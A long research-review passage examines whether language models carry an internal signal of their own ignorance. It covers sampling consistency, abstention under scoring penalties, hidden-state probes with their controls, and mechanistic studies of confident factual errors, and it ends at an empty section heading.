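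If semantic entropy is higher on wrong answers than on right ones, by more than the wording predicts, that counts against the missing-signal hypothesis. The output probabilities then carry a signal of ignorance, even though each answer may sound certain on its own. Low entropy on a wrong answer is compatible with both hypotheses. It can also happen by chance in sampling, since a model that gives the same year 80% of the time will give it five times in a row about a third of the time.

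Repeated sampling does little to reveal the errors in Scientist QA. When Hu and colleagues ran the questions on Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. On the questions for which Llama had both supporting facts, semantic entropy reached 0.52, while the best of three methods that use hidden states reached 0.73. The hidden states may therefore have contained a signal that repeated sampling did not reveal.

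Asking twice works much better on obscure facts, even with closed frontier models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They collected two answers to each question and had the same model judge whether the two were consistent. They kept the first answer if so, and otherwise counted the result as "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers with and without this check. The paper reports the percentage right and the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the wrong percentages here are calculated from those two figures.

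| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones. Roughly four in five of the discarded answers were wrong, compared with just under half of all the answers GPT-5 gave. The check also discarded a disproportionate share of wrong answers from the other three models. For many of these errors, the models' behaviour contained information about their unreliability that a single answer did not show.

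This is good evidence for an unexpressed signal, but some of the effect may reflect how hard the questions look. Kalai and colleagues designed the check to illustrate a remedy for hallucination and did not compare it with a classifier that reads only the question. GPT-5 was also still wrong on 14% of questions after the check. Its two answers to those questions mostly agreed, so it may either lack a signal of its ignorance there or fail to express one.

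### Rewording the question

Rewording a question tests whether an error depends on the phrasing. Kim and colleagues collected errors from two mid-sized models and found that, in most cases, some variant of the question produced a right answer. They call the errors that persisted across every variant, without any expression of doubt, confabulations. "Persistent errors" is a clearer term, because work on semantic entropy, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, uses "confabulations" for answers that change from one sample to the next.

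To test whether the two groups of errors differ in practice, Kim and colleagues gave 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations only the original wording of each question. The seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the errors that rewording could fix and 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. This supports the view that rewording a question shows whether a model can reach a fact.

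On average, the seven detection methods missed about the same share of both groups, 34% of persistent errors and 36% of correctable ones. If persistent errors come from absent facts, then absent facts produced about as much measurable uncertainty as facts the model had but failed to retrieve. However, results varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any single method.

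When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share of questions on which the models gave no right answer but expressed some doubt rose from 2% to 32%. This rise does not by itself show that the models had a signal all along and expressed it only when allowed to, because the figures cover only questions that the models had first answered wrongly. If the same instruction made them decline just as often on questions they had answered correctly, the doubt would carry no information about ignorance.

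Chance could also produce some of the rise. If one "I don't know" in ten variants is enough to count as doubt, a model that declined at random on 4% of its tries would seem to express doubt on a third of all questions.

An experimenter can fill this gap by giving the instruction on both known and unknown questions, with the same number of tries for each. If the model declines more often on the unknown ones, and the wording doesn't explain the difference, the model has a signal of its own ignorance.

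### Making wrong answers cost points

A model may have a signal and guess anyway because nothing in the prompt discourages guessing. The experimenter can change this by stating a scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, the average score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

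This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Setting *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) puts the break-even point at a chosen threshold *t*, so the model should answer only when *p* exceeds *t*.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should decline. If the model has a 9% chance of being right about Vaalund, it loses 2.64 points on average by naming a year.

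*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of this rule, notes that the rule gives an incentive to decline but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right. A poor score can therefore come from a missing signal or from a good signal that the model doesn't use.

#### Why guessing is the default

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors, so the threshold for answering is zero. Even with a 9% chance of being right, a model scores better on average by answering than by declining, which earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. They argue that developers choose training data and methods by such scores, and so end up with models that guess. This would lead even a model with an excellent signal of its own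 ignorance to guess.

In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that invented answers begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the rate of invented answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has been through only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

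This explains why a model produces false birthdays, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a signal of its ignorance. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it can't pick the right one, but the even spread distinguishes this birthday from one it has learned.

#### What counts as a response to the penalty

If a model declines more often when errors are penalized more heavily, we can conclude that it has an ignorance signal only if the extra refusals fall mainly on questions it would have got wrong. To select those questions, the model has to compute something that differs between them and the questions it would have got right, which is what an ignorance signal is. A model that declines at random in response to a heavier penalty needs no such signal.

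In this invented example, a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it loses 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −60 |
| Declines 40 at random | 36 | 24 | 40 | 60% | −36 |
| Declines 40, of which 32 would have been wrong | 52 | 8 | 40 | 87% | +28 |

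A model that declines questions at random improves its score by 24 points without any signal of its own ignorance, so neither more refusals nor a better score shows that a model has one. The experimenter can instead check accuracy on the questions the model still answers. Better still, the experimenter can ask every question again, telling the model always to answer, and compare accuracy on the questions it had declined with accuracy on the rest.

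Kalai and colleagues published figures for two small OpenAI models that allow a rough version of this comparison. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, and left 1.5% unanswered.

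Answering another 61.7% of the questions raised the share of right answers by only 5.8 percentage points. If GPT-5-mini did equally well both times on the questions it had answered at first, it was right on about 9% of those it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. This strong selectivity counts against the missing-signal hypothesis for a large share of GPT-5-mini's potential errors. The signal might still be partly a judgement about which questions look obscure, and ruling that out would require a comparison with the questions' wording.

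With no stated rule, the other model, o4-mini, left only 2.6% of the questions unanswered and was wrong on 76.8%. It may have had as good a signal of its own ignorance as GPT-5-mini and guessed regardless, or it may have had none. There is almost no way to tell which from its answers, because it left so few questions unanswered.

#### Models that barely respond

Kalai and colleagues also gave the four larger models in the earlier table explicit thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, where each error lost 3 and 9 points respectively, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

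*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that the size of the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect on 11 frontier models. The tests covered school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100 points. Even at 100 points, the models hardly ever declined to answer. The difference in questions may partly explain the contrast with SimpleQA. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, which a model either has or doesn't, while a wrong solution to a mathematics problem comes with reasoning that may look sound at every step.

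*Honesty over Accuracy* concludes that the models lack a reliable learned policy for deciding when to decline. This leaves open whether they have a signal of their own ignorance that they fail to use. Results from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) suggest that some models have one. The models in that study also kept answering as penalties rose, but their scores improved significantly when the researchers applied the scoring rule themselves, using the confidence the models had stated.

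How a prompt offers the choice to abstain can matter more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several examples. An explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions, and an added "Unknown" option increased refusals on true-or-false items. In another experiment, GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of items when told to answer if it was more than 10% sure. Frontier models made better choices about when to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

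An experiment that adds a penalty and an invitation to decline together therefore can't show which one changed the model's behaviour. The prompt should offer "I don't know" in the same words at every penalty, including zero.

### How often current models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning made performance worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. These models are more than a year old. The benchmark also mixes gaps in a model's knowledge with questions that nobody could answer, so we can't tell from a low score which kind of signal was absent or unused.

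Newer models also tend to continue where a person might ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 picked out puzzle pieces from a partner's descriptions. When asked separately which piece the partner meant, the models spread their estimates more widely as the descriptions became vaguer. But they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns.

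The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score at the time. According to the site, the model gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten questions beyond its knowledge. If that means nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer about 5%.

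Often giving wrong answers instead of declining doesn't show that a model lacks an ignorance signal, because how often it does this depends heavily on the instructions. On SimpleQA with no stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 25% of the questions it failed to get right and declined the rest. When it was told that only right answers counted, that share rose to 98%.

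## Looking for a signal in the hidden states

When a model answers nearly every question, as o4-mini did, we can learn almost nothing from its answers about whether it has a signal of its own ignorance. If the model's parameters are public, researchers can train a probe to predict from its hidden states which questions it can answer. Many published probes have an AUROC above 0.9, but that score is hard to interpret because a probe can reach it by detecting hard questions, odd names or quirks of a dataset.

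### Building the probe

The researcher first chooses the token at which to read the hidden state. The state at the last token of the question can reflect the whole question but none of the answer, so this is the natural place to look for a signal of ignorance. Probes at later tokens can score higher. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that signals of correctness were concentrated on the tokens of the answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) found a similar pattern in attention, with the strongest signal on names and numbers. But a probe that reads the state at "1843" may be detecting a poor fit between the year and the name, which the model may have computed only after producing the year. At the end of the answer, a probe can also pick up the answer's length.

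The best layer varies with the model and the task, though the choice sometimes matters little. When van Dijk dropped the early, middle or late layers from a probe of attention patterns in a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.014. Researchers who try 40 layers and report the best test score will still overstate the result, so they should choose the layer using only the training questions.

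The next step is to split the questions so that no person or place appears in both the training and the test set. Otherwise the probe can learn from a training question about Vaalund to label questions about him "can't answer", and do the same in the test. Holding out whole topics, such as sport, makes the test stricter.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns a hidden state *h* into a probability using a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

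*P*(can't answer | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

A hidden state often contains 4,000 numbers or more. A linear classifier with a weight for each number can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand questions perfectly, even a random one, so its score on the training questions is not evidence of a signal. *Regularisation* reduces this problem by adding a penalty to the average loss that the fitting procedure minimises. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, and it favours patterns that many questions share. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best on a held-back part of the training set.

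Finally, the researcher computes the AUROC on the test questions and an interval around it. One way to get the interval is to draw 1,000 new test sets at random from the original, each the same size and with repeats allowed. The researcher computes the AUROC on each and reports the range of the middle 95%. An AUROC of 0.70 has an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 with 50 questions of each kind, and about 0.67 to 0.73 with 500 of each kind.

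### Controls

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a high score.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure | The probe overfits, or the search for the best layer inflates the score |
| Text only | Trains a classifier on the wording of the questions | The wording gives the label away |
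| Other model | Predicts this model's successes from a different model's hidden states | Some questions are hard for every model |
| Output probabilities | Scores each question by the probability of the model's answer | The signal is already visible in the output |
| New dataset | Applies the finished probe, unchanged, to questions from another source | The probe relies on quirks of one dataset |

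Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran several of these controls on six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. With shuffled labels, their probes scored between 0.47 and 0.52, close to chance, as expected. They also ran a text-only control on SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable factual questions with unanswerable ones like "Did we invent math or discover it?" The probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.995, but a classifier that only counts words reached 0.94. The two kinds of question came from different sources, and the difference in style was enough to tell them apart.

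Matched questions make the text-only control much harder to pass by accident. In their version of another dataset, MuSiQue, every question appears twice, once with passages that contain the answer and once with a passage missing. The word-counting classifier scored 0.48 on this set. Word counts are a crude measure of text, though, so a stronger text classifier might find cues that they miss.

Fewer studies use the other-model control. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small nonlinear probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether Llama 2 7B would produce a poor response. The probe was right 84.3% of the time on average across 15 kinds of task, including translation and question answering. They labelled a response only when three automatic measures of quality agreed, which removed the borderline cases and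 made prediction easier.

Ji and colleagues then tried to predict Llama 2's failures from the hidden states of another model, Mistral 7B. On question answering, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0%. On dialogue, summarisation and translation, it fell by between 1.7 and 3.8 percentage points. They stress that Llama 2's own states were still the best predictor. But Mistral's states don't contain any estimate Llama 2 makes of its own knowledge, so most of the probe's success may come from properties of the prompts that both models represent. With only the first experiment, a researcher could have mistaken a probe that detects hard questions for evidence that Llama 2 has a signal of its own ignorance.

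This control can also be too strict. Two models trained on much the same web pages will lack many of the same facts, so a genuine signal of ignorance in Mistral would also predict Llama 2's errors. One solution is to use only questions that exactly one of the two models can answer. Suppose model A alone can answer 100 of them, model B alone can answer another 100, and the two groups are equally hard for other models. A probe on A's hidden states that detects only general difficulty will then score about 0.5 at predicting A's successes, while one that detects A's own signal will do better. The researcher still needs a text-only classifier on these 200 questions, because A may have learned more about sport and B more about chemistry, and a probe could then score above 0.5 by detecting the topic. Kadavath and colleagues found a small model-specific effect when they swapped the training labels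 of two models.

The baseline from output probabilities tests whether the ignorance signal is hidden. If the probe does no better than the probability of the answer, it has still found a signal, but not a hidden one. This baseline is especially important for probes of the last layer, because the model computes its next-token distribution directly from that layer's hidden state.

Transfer to a new dataset is a demanding test that many probes do badly on. Ji and colleagues trained a probe on question answering that got 73.3% accuracy on new question-answering datasets but 65.1% on translation. A probe trained on translation got only 37.5% on question answering. Orgad and colleagues' error detectors also did not transfer universally across ten tasks. Good transfer can still be misleading if the two datasets share a flaw. The word-counting classifier scored 0.89 to 0.91 when Kamiński and colleagues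 trained it on SelfAware and tested it on a second set of unanswerable questions, or the reverse.

### Questions with missing information

The evidence for a signal is strong when the answer is missing from the text the model is given. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions that the accompanying passage might not answer. The researchers trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply, using 800 examples from each of three datasets.

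With an ordinary prompt, the models often made up an answer, but the probes identified the unanswerable questions with F1 scores of 75.5 to 90.4. F1 combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. On the dataset SQuAD, flagging every question gives an F1 of 67, while the probes scored 82.8 to 90.4. On Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable, flagging every question gives 82, and the probes scored 85.5 to 87.3. The result is convincing for SQuAD but much less so for Natural Questions. Slobodkin and colleagues used probes of the first layer as a baseline, but these scored below 50, worse than flagging every question, so they are a weak substitute for a good text-only classifier.

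Flan-T5, the smallest model, was much better at declining the right Natural Questions items when the prompt explained what to do with an unanswerable question. Its F1 rose from 5.7 to 85.6, while the probe's score barely changed, from 86.1 to 86.2. This is consistent with the model already having the signal under the ordinary prompt but not expressing it. Under that prompt, a refusal also often appeared among the model's less probable replies, so the signal had probably affected the output probabilities without changing the printed answer.

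Slobodkin and colleagues also removed the linear signal from the hidden state of Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, as it started its reply. Its F1 at declining unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so its behaviour depended at least partly on what they had removed. It also gave exactly the expected answer to fewer of the answerable questions (82.0%, down from 87.1%), so the removal had side effects.

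Kamiński and colleagues asked whether different kinds of missing information produce the same signal. A probe trained on one set of passage questions and tested on another scored 0.77 to 0.90. Between two sets of mathematics problems with a missing quantity, probes scored 0.77 to 0.97. Transfer between mathematics and passages was erratic, with scores from 0.66 to 0.94 at one layer. After the researchers added two datasets, the layer selected by their rule changed in three of the six models, and some scores fell far below chance, the lowest to 0.17.

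Questions that nobody can answer seemed at first to produce a separate signal, because a probe trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics datasets. Kamiński and colleagues then removed the part of each hidden state that they could predict from the question's words. Scores on that dataset rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, which suggests that wording had caused some of the apparent separation. The researchers leave open whether the signal is separate.

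Researchers found no evidence that the hidden states carry a signal beyond the text in conversations where a user reveals the details of a task one turn at a time. Probes trained on such conversations distinguished turns with too little information from turns with enough at an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier using word counts from the user's messages reached 0.91. When the researchers compared only turns at the same point in a conversation, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the word-count classifier averaged 0.79.

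The same study used probes to decide when four of the models should decline single questions. The share of questions the models handled correctly, by declining or by giving the right answer, rose from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did slightly better, at 58–66%. The models could therefore use at least as much of the missing information when prompted to.

In all these experiments, the answer is either missing from the prompt or unknown to everyone. A model can examine a word problem and detect that the train's speed is missing, but it can't use this method to detect that it never learned Vaalund's birth year.

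### Unfamiliar names

A person who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might still truthfully say that he is Australian. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) calls this move to a safer, more general statement a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers try to be informative and to assert only what they know. The researchers tested whether language models have the signals needed for such a retreat and whether they use them to retreat.

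The researchers used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its training data are public, so they could count how often each name appeared there. They took real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and had another model, Gemma, invent names in a similar style. In the samples they checked, the median count for real names was between 112 and 1,989, depending on the type of fact, while for invented names it was between 0 and 2.

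A linear probe at the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best in layers just before the middle. A second probe, applied to the hidden state immediately before the completion, predicted whether the model was about to write something specific, such as "Victoria", or general, such as "a region in Australia". This probe did well in the later layers, and better in the 12-billion-parameter model than in one with 1.4 billion.

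The models nevertheless overwhelmingly chose specific completions, for invented names as well as real ones. Srinivas and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to correct general completions and wrong specific ones. The smallest models gave higher probability to the general completions, but the larger ones favored the specific ones. Adding context about the person strengthened the preference for specific completions.

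The probe may be detecting familiarity with a name rather than ignorance, because the label records whether the name is real, not whether the model knows where the person was born. The study also reports no text-only classifier to rule out that the probe relies on a pattern in the names Gemma invented.

The failure to retreat to general statements also has a simpler explanation than an unused signal. Pythia models are trained only to predict text, and in ordinary text "was born in" usually comes before a specific place, however obscure the person. Naming a town is a sensible prediction even if the person's name never appeared in the model's training data. Some of the general alternatives also make strange sentences, such as "Allan Peiper was born in his birthplace". The experiment shows that a signal of familiarity can exist without making a model's statements more cautious, but models trained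 to answer questions and admit uncertainty might behave differently.

### Reading answers after they are written

Many hallucination detectors read the hidden states of a finished answer and predict whether it is wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other open models, the smallest with 3.8 billion parameters.

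Four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which tracks changes in the hidden state between upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its usual form. Its score fell to 0.62 when they had the model write its responses freely, so most of the probe's apparent success had come from the dataset's format.

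The other two datasets contain answers written without the solution in view. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, the two best-documented probes trained on answers labelled right or wrong reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. Most methods that don't need such labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68. On RAGTruth, where experts checked answers against supplied passages, nearly every method scored close to chance, including the probes that did well on HaluBench. The paper's text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all RAGTruth scores, but its results table also lists a 0.78 and a 0.39.

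Even the good result on HaluBench is hard to interpret. The paper gives the text-only score as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another, and the higher figure matches the advantage it reports for the probe. If 0.77 is right, wording alone accounts for about two-thirds of the probe's improvement over chance. All twelve models also seem to have processed the same answers with the same labels. If so, a good score shows that a model's hidden states help distinguish right from wrong answers written by other systems, not that they contain a signal of the model's own ignorance. The many scores near chance are stronger evidence against particular detectors than against the existence of a signal, because probes trained on labels succeeded on some of the same data.

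*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on answers that the models wrote themselves. The researchers first repeated a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, whose probe, a small neural network called SAPLMA, classifies statements as true or false. On simple statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", the probe was right 83% of the time at the best layer of Llama 2 7B. When the researchers replaced random falsehoods with ones the model found plausible, the best average accuracy fell to 77%.

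They then asked Llama 2 7B and the older OPT-6.7B each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers were right only 56% to 59% of the time on average, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This design controls for question difficulty more thoroughly than a text-only or other-model control, because each question supplies about as many right answers as wrong ones. But it can't detect the signal that matters most for ignorance. Before the answer begins, the hidden state is the same on all ten tries, so a signal that the model is likely to fail on this question would be equally present before right and wrong answers and couldn't help to sort them. The low score is evidence that these probes can't pick out the correct answers when the model gets the same question right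 on some tries and wrong on others. It is little evidence of whether the model can distinguish questions it always gets right from questions it always gets wrong.

Measuring accuracy may also hide part of a signal. On 245 sentences that OPT had written in the earlier experiment, the repeated probe's cut-off was badly placed, so its accuracy was only 64% even though its AUROC was 0.77. But when Servedio and colleagues moved the cut-off for the TriviaQA answers, they saw no real improvement.

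### When a failed probe means something

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, and training may not find that probe. Apart from sampling error, a trained probe's score is therefore a lower bound on the score the hidden states allow. Slobodkin and colleagues make this point about their own linear probes, since a model may encode answerability nonlinearly.

Wrong labels also lower the score. If one label in ten is wrong at random in each group, even a perfect signal has a measured AUROC of only 0.90, or 0.80 if one in five is wrong. A signal that would score 0.60 with clean labels would score 0.56 with one wrong label in five, and a small test set couldn't distinguish that score from guessing.

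Suppose a probe scores an AUROC of 0.52, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.55, on pairs of questions matched for the fame of the person and the type of fact. To make this null result persuasive, the researcher can use the same procedure and number of examples to probe for something the hidden states should contain, such as whether the person is a musician or an athlete. If that probe also fails, the method is at fault. A more sensitive check is to add a weak artificial signal to the hidden states of the "can't answer" questions. If the probe detects an added signal that would give an AUROC of 0.60 on its own, it would probably have found a natural linear signal of that strength.

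The researcher should also plot the score against the number of training questions. A curve still rising at 2,000 questions means the probe needs more data, while a flat curve near 0.5 suggests more data won't help. The search should cover every layer and several token positions, include a small nonlinear probe, and give similar results in more than one model. The conclusion can then state a limit, for example that no linear or small nonlinear probe trained on 5,000 questions exceeded 0.55. A null result is also more convincing when there is an independent reason to expect it, for example when a model produces confident errors in the same way as correct recall.

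## Confident errors that look like knowledge inside the model

A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago instead of Honolulu. Unlike an invented birth year for Henrik Vaalund, this error rests on an association the model learned, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. If the model produces the false answer the same way it produces true ones, its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong. Errors of this kind provide the strongest evidence for the missing-signal hypothesis.

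### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual sentences, for example by adding "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, the study used about 1,200 sentences, all of which the model completed correctly.

The early layers gather information about the subject. Their MLPs, the components that process each position separately, add associations to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted this hidden state into next-token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer, and looked at the 50 most probable tokens. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, close to half of a subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in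 Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

The middle layers then carry information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Only attention can move information between positions, so the researchers blocked it in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered that probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in somewhat later layers.

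Finally, the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation. In about 70% of cases, attention heads did this. (Heads are the parallel units that make up an attention step.)

None of these steps checks whether an association is true. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as additive: the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens each raise the scores of possible answers. In an invented example, the name Obama adds 5 to Chicago's score and 3 to Honolulu's, while the words "was born in the city of" add 4 to Chicago's and 5 to Honolulu's. Chicago then scores 9 and Honolulu, the correct answer, scores 8. Because the model exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, this 1-point lead makes Chicago 2.7 times as probable as Honolulu.

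### Errors that rely on the subject

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether false answers follow the same route. Their 12,293 prompts asked for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They gave the prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and, in a parallel run, to Mistral-7B. They use Obama's birthplace as an illustration, but the test included no questions about places.

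For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the next-token distribution shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the original distribution, *Q* the distribution after blocking and *A* the average of the two, the divergence is

*JS*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*a<sub>i</sub>*) + ½ Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* log₂(*q<sub>i</sub>*/*a<sub>i</sub>*)

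The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no token in common. If there are only two possible answers and blocking changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.15 bits.

Cheang and colleagues called an error *associated* if its shift exceeded the average shift for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. The HACK scheme records whether the model has the right fact, and an associated error can occur in either case. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. Associated errors were more common for well-known people. They made up 14% of answers and 29% of errors in the group with the most Wikipedia page views, but only about 1% of both in the group with the fewest.

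Inside LLaMA, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject or of the last token changed the output strongly for both, but much less for unassociated errors. The last-token hidden states of different prompts started out alike in all three groups, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the prompts' shared wording, which dominates when little information about the subject reaches the last token. Both correct answers and associated errors also had concentrated output probabilities.

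The researchers then tried to detect the errors. They trained each probe on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five random splits.

| Method | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
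| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different Mistral figures for the first and last rows, but the pattern is the same. Sampling five answers and checking their agreement gave similar results for LLaMA, with 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated ones.

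Page views alone separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from its correct answers at 0.87. A probe that detected only how famous a person is could therefore have scored close to the 0.93. It would also have failed on associated errors, as the real probes largely did.

Training the model to decline produced the same split. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. On new questions, the model declined 82% of the unassociated group but only 28% of the associated group, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions from that group and 23.5% from the unassociated group.

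### Whether the sorting creates the result

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much the model relied on the subject, then reported that the two groups differ in how the model uses the subject. They acknowledge that this makes the attention results unsurprising. They reply that corrupting the hidden states of the subject and of the last token produces the same pattern, and that this corruption wasn't used to sort the errors. This helps only a little, because all three interventions disrupt the same path from the subject to the answer. If an answer changes when the model can't attend to the subject, it will probably also change when the subject's hidden states are corrupted.

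The detection scores are less circular, because sorting errors by how much they rely on the subject can't fully explain them. Suppose that errors relied on the subject exactly as much as correct answers, and that half of each lay above the average. A probe that measured only reliance could rank every associated error above the less reliant half of the correct answers, but would do no better than chance on the other half, giving an AUROC of 0.75. With the ranking reversed, it would also score 0.75 on unassociated errors. The attention probe instead scored 0.58 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. A more likely explanation is that most errors rely on the subject far less than correct answers do, and that the rest are hard to tell from knowledge.

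Poor detection still doesn't prove that LLaMA has no signal for associated errors. The last-token probe read only the final layer, and the subject probe read only three layers. The best probe also scored 0.69, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.72, which is clearly better than guessing. It's unclear what that probe detected, because the study has no text-only classifier to rule out cues such as the type of question.

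### Familiar names and unreliable answers

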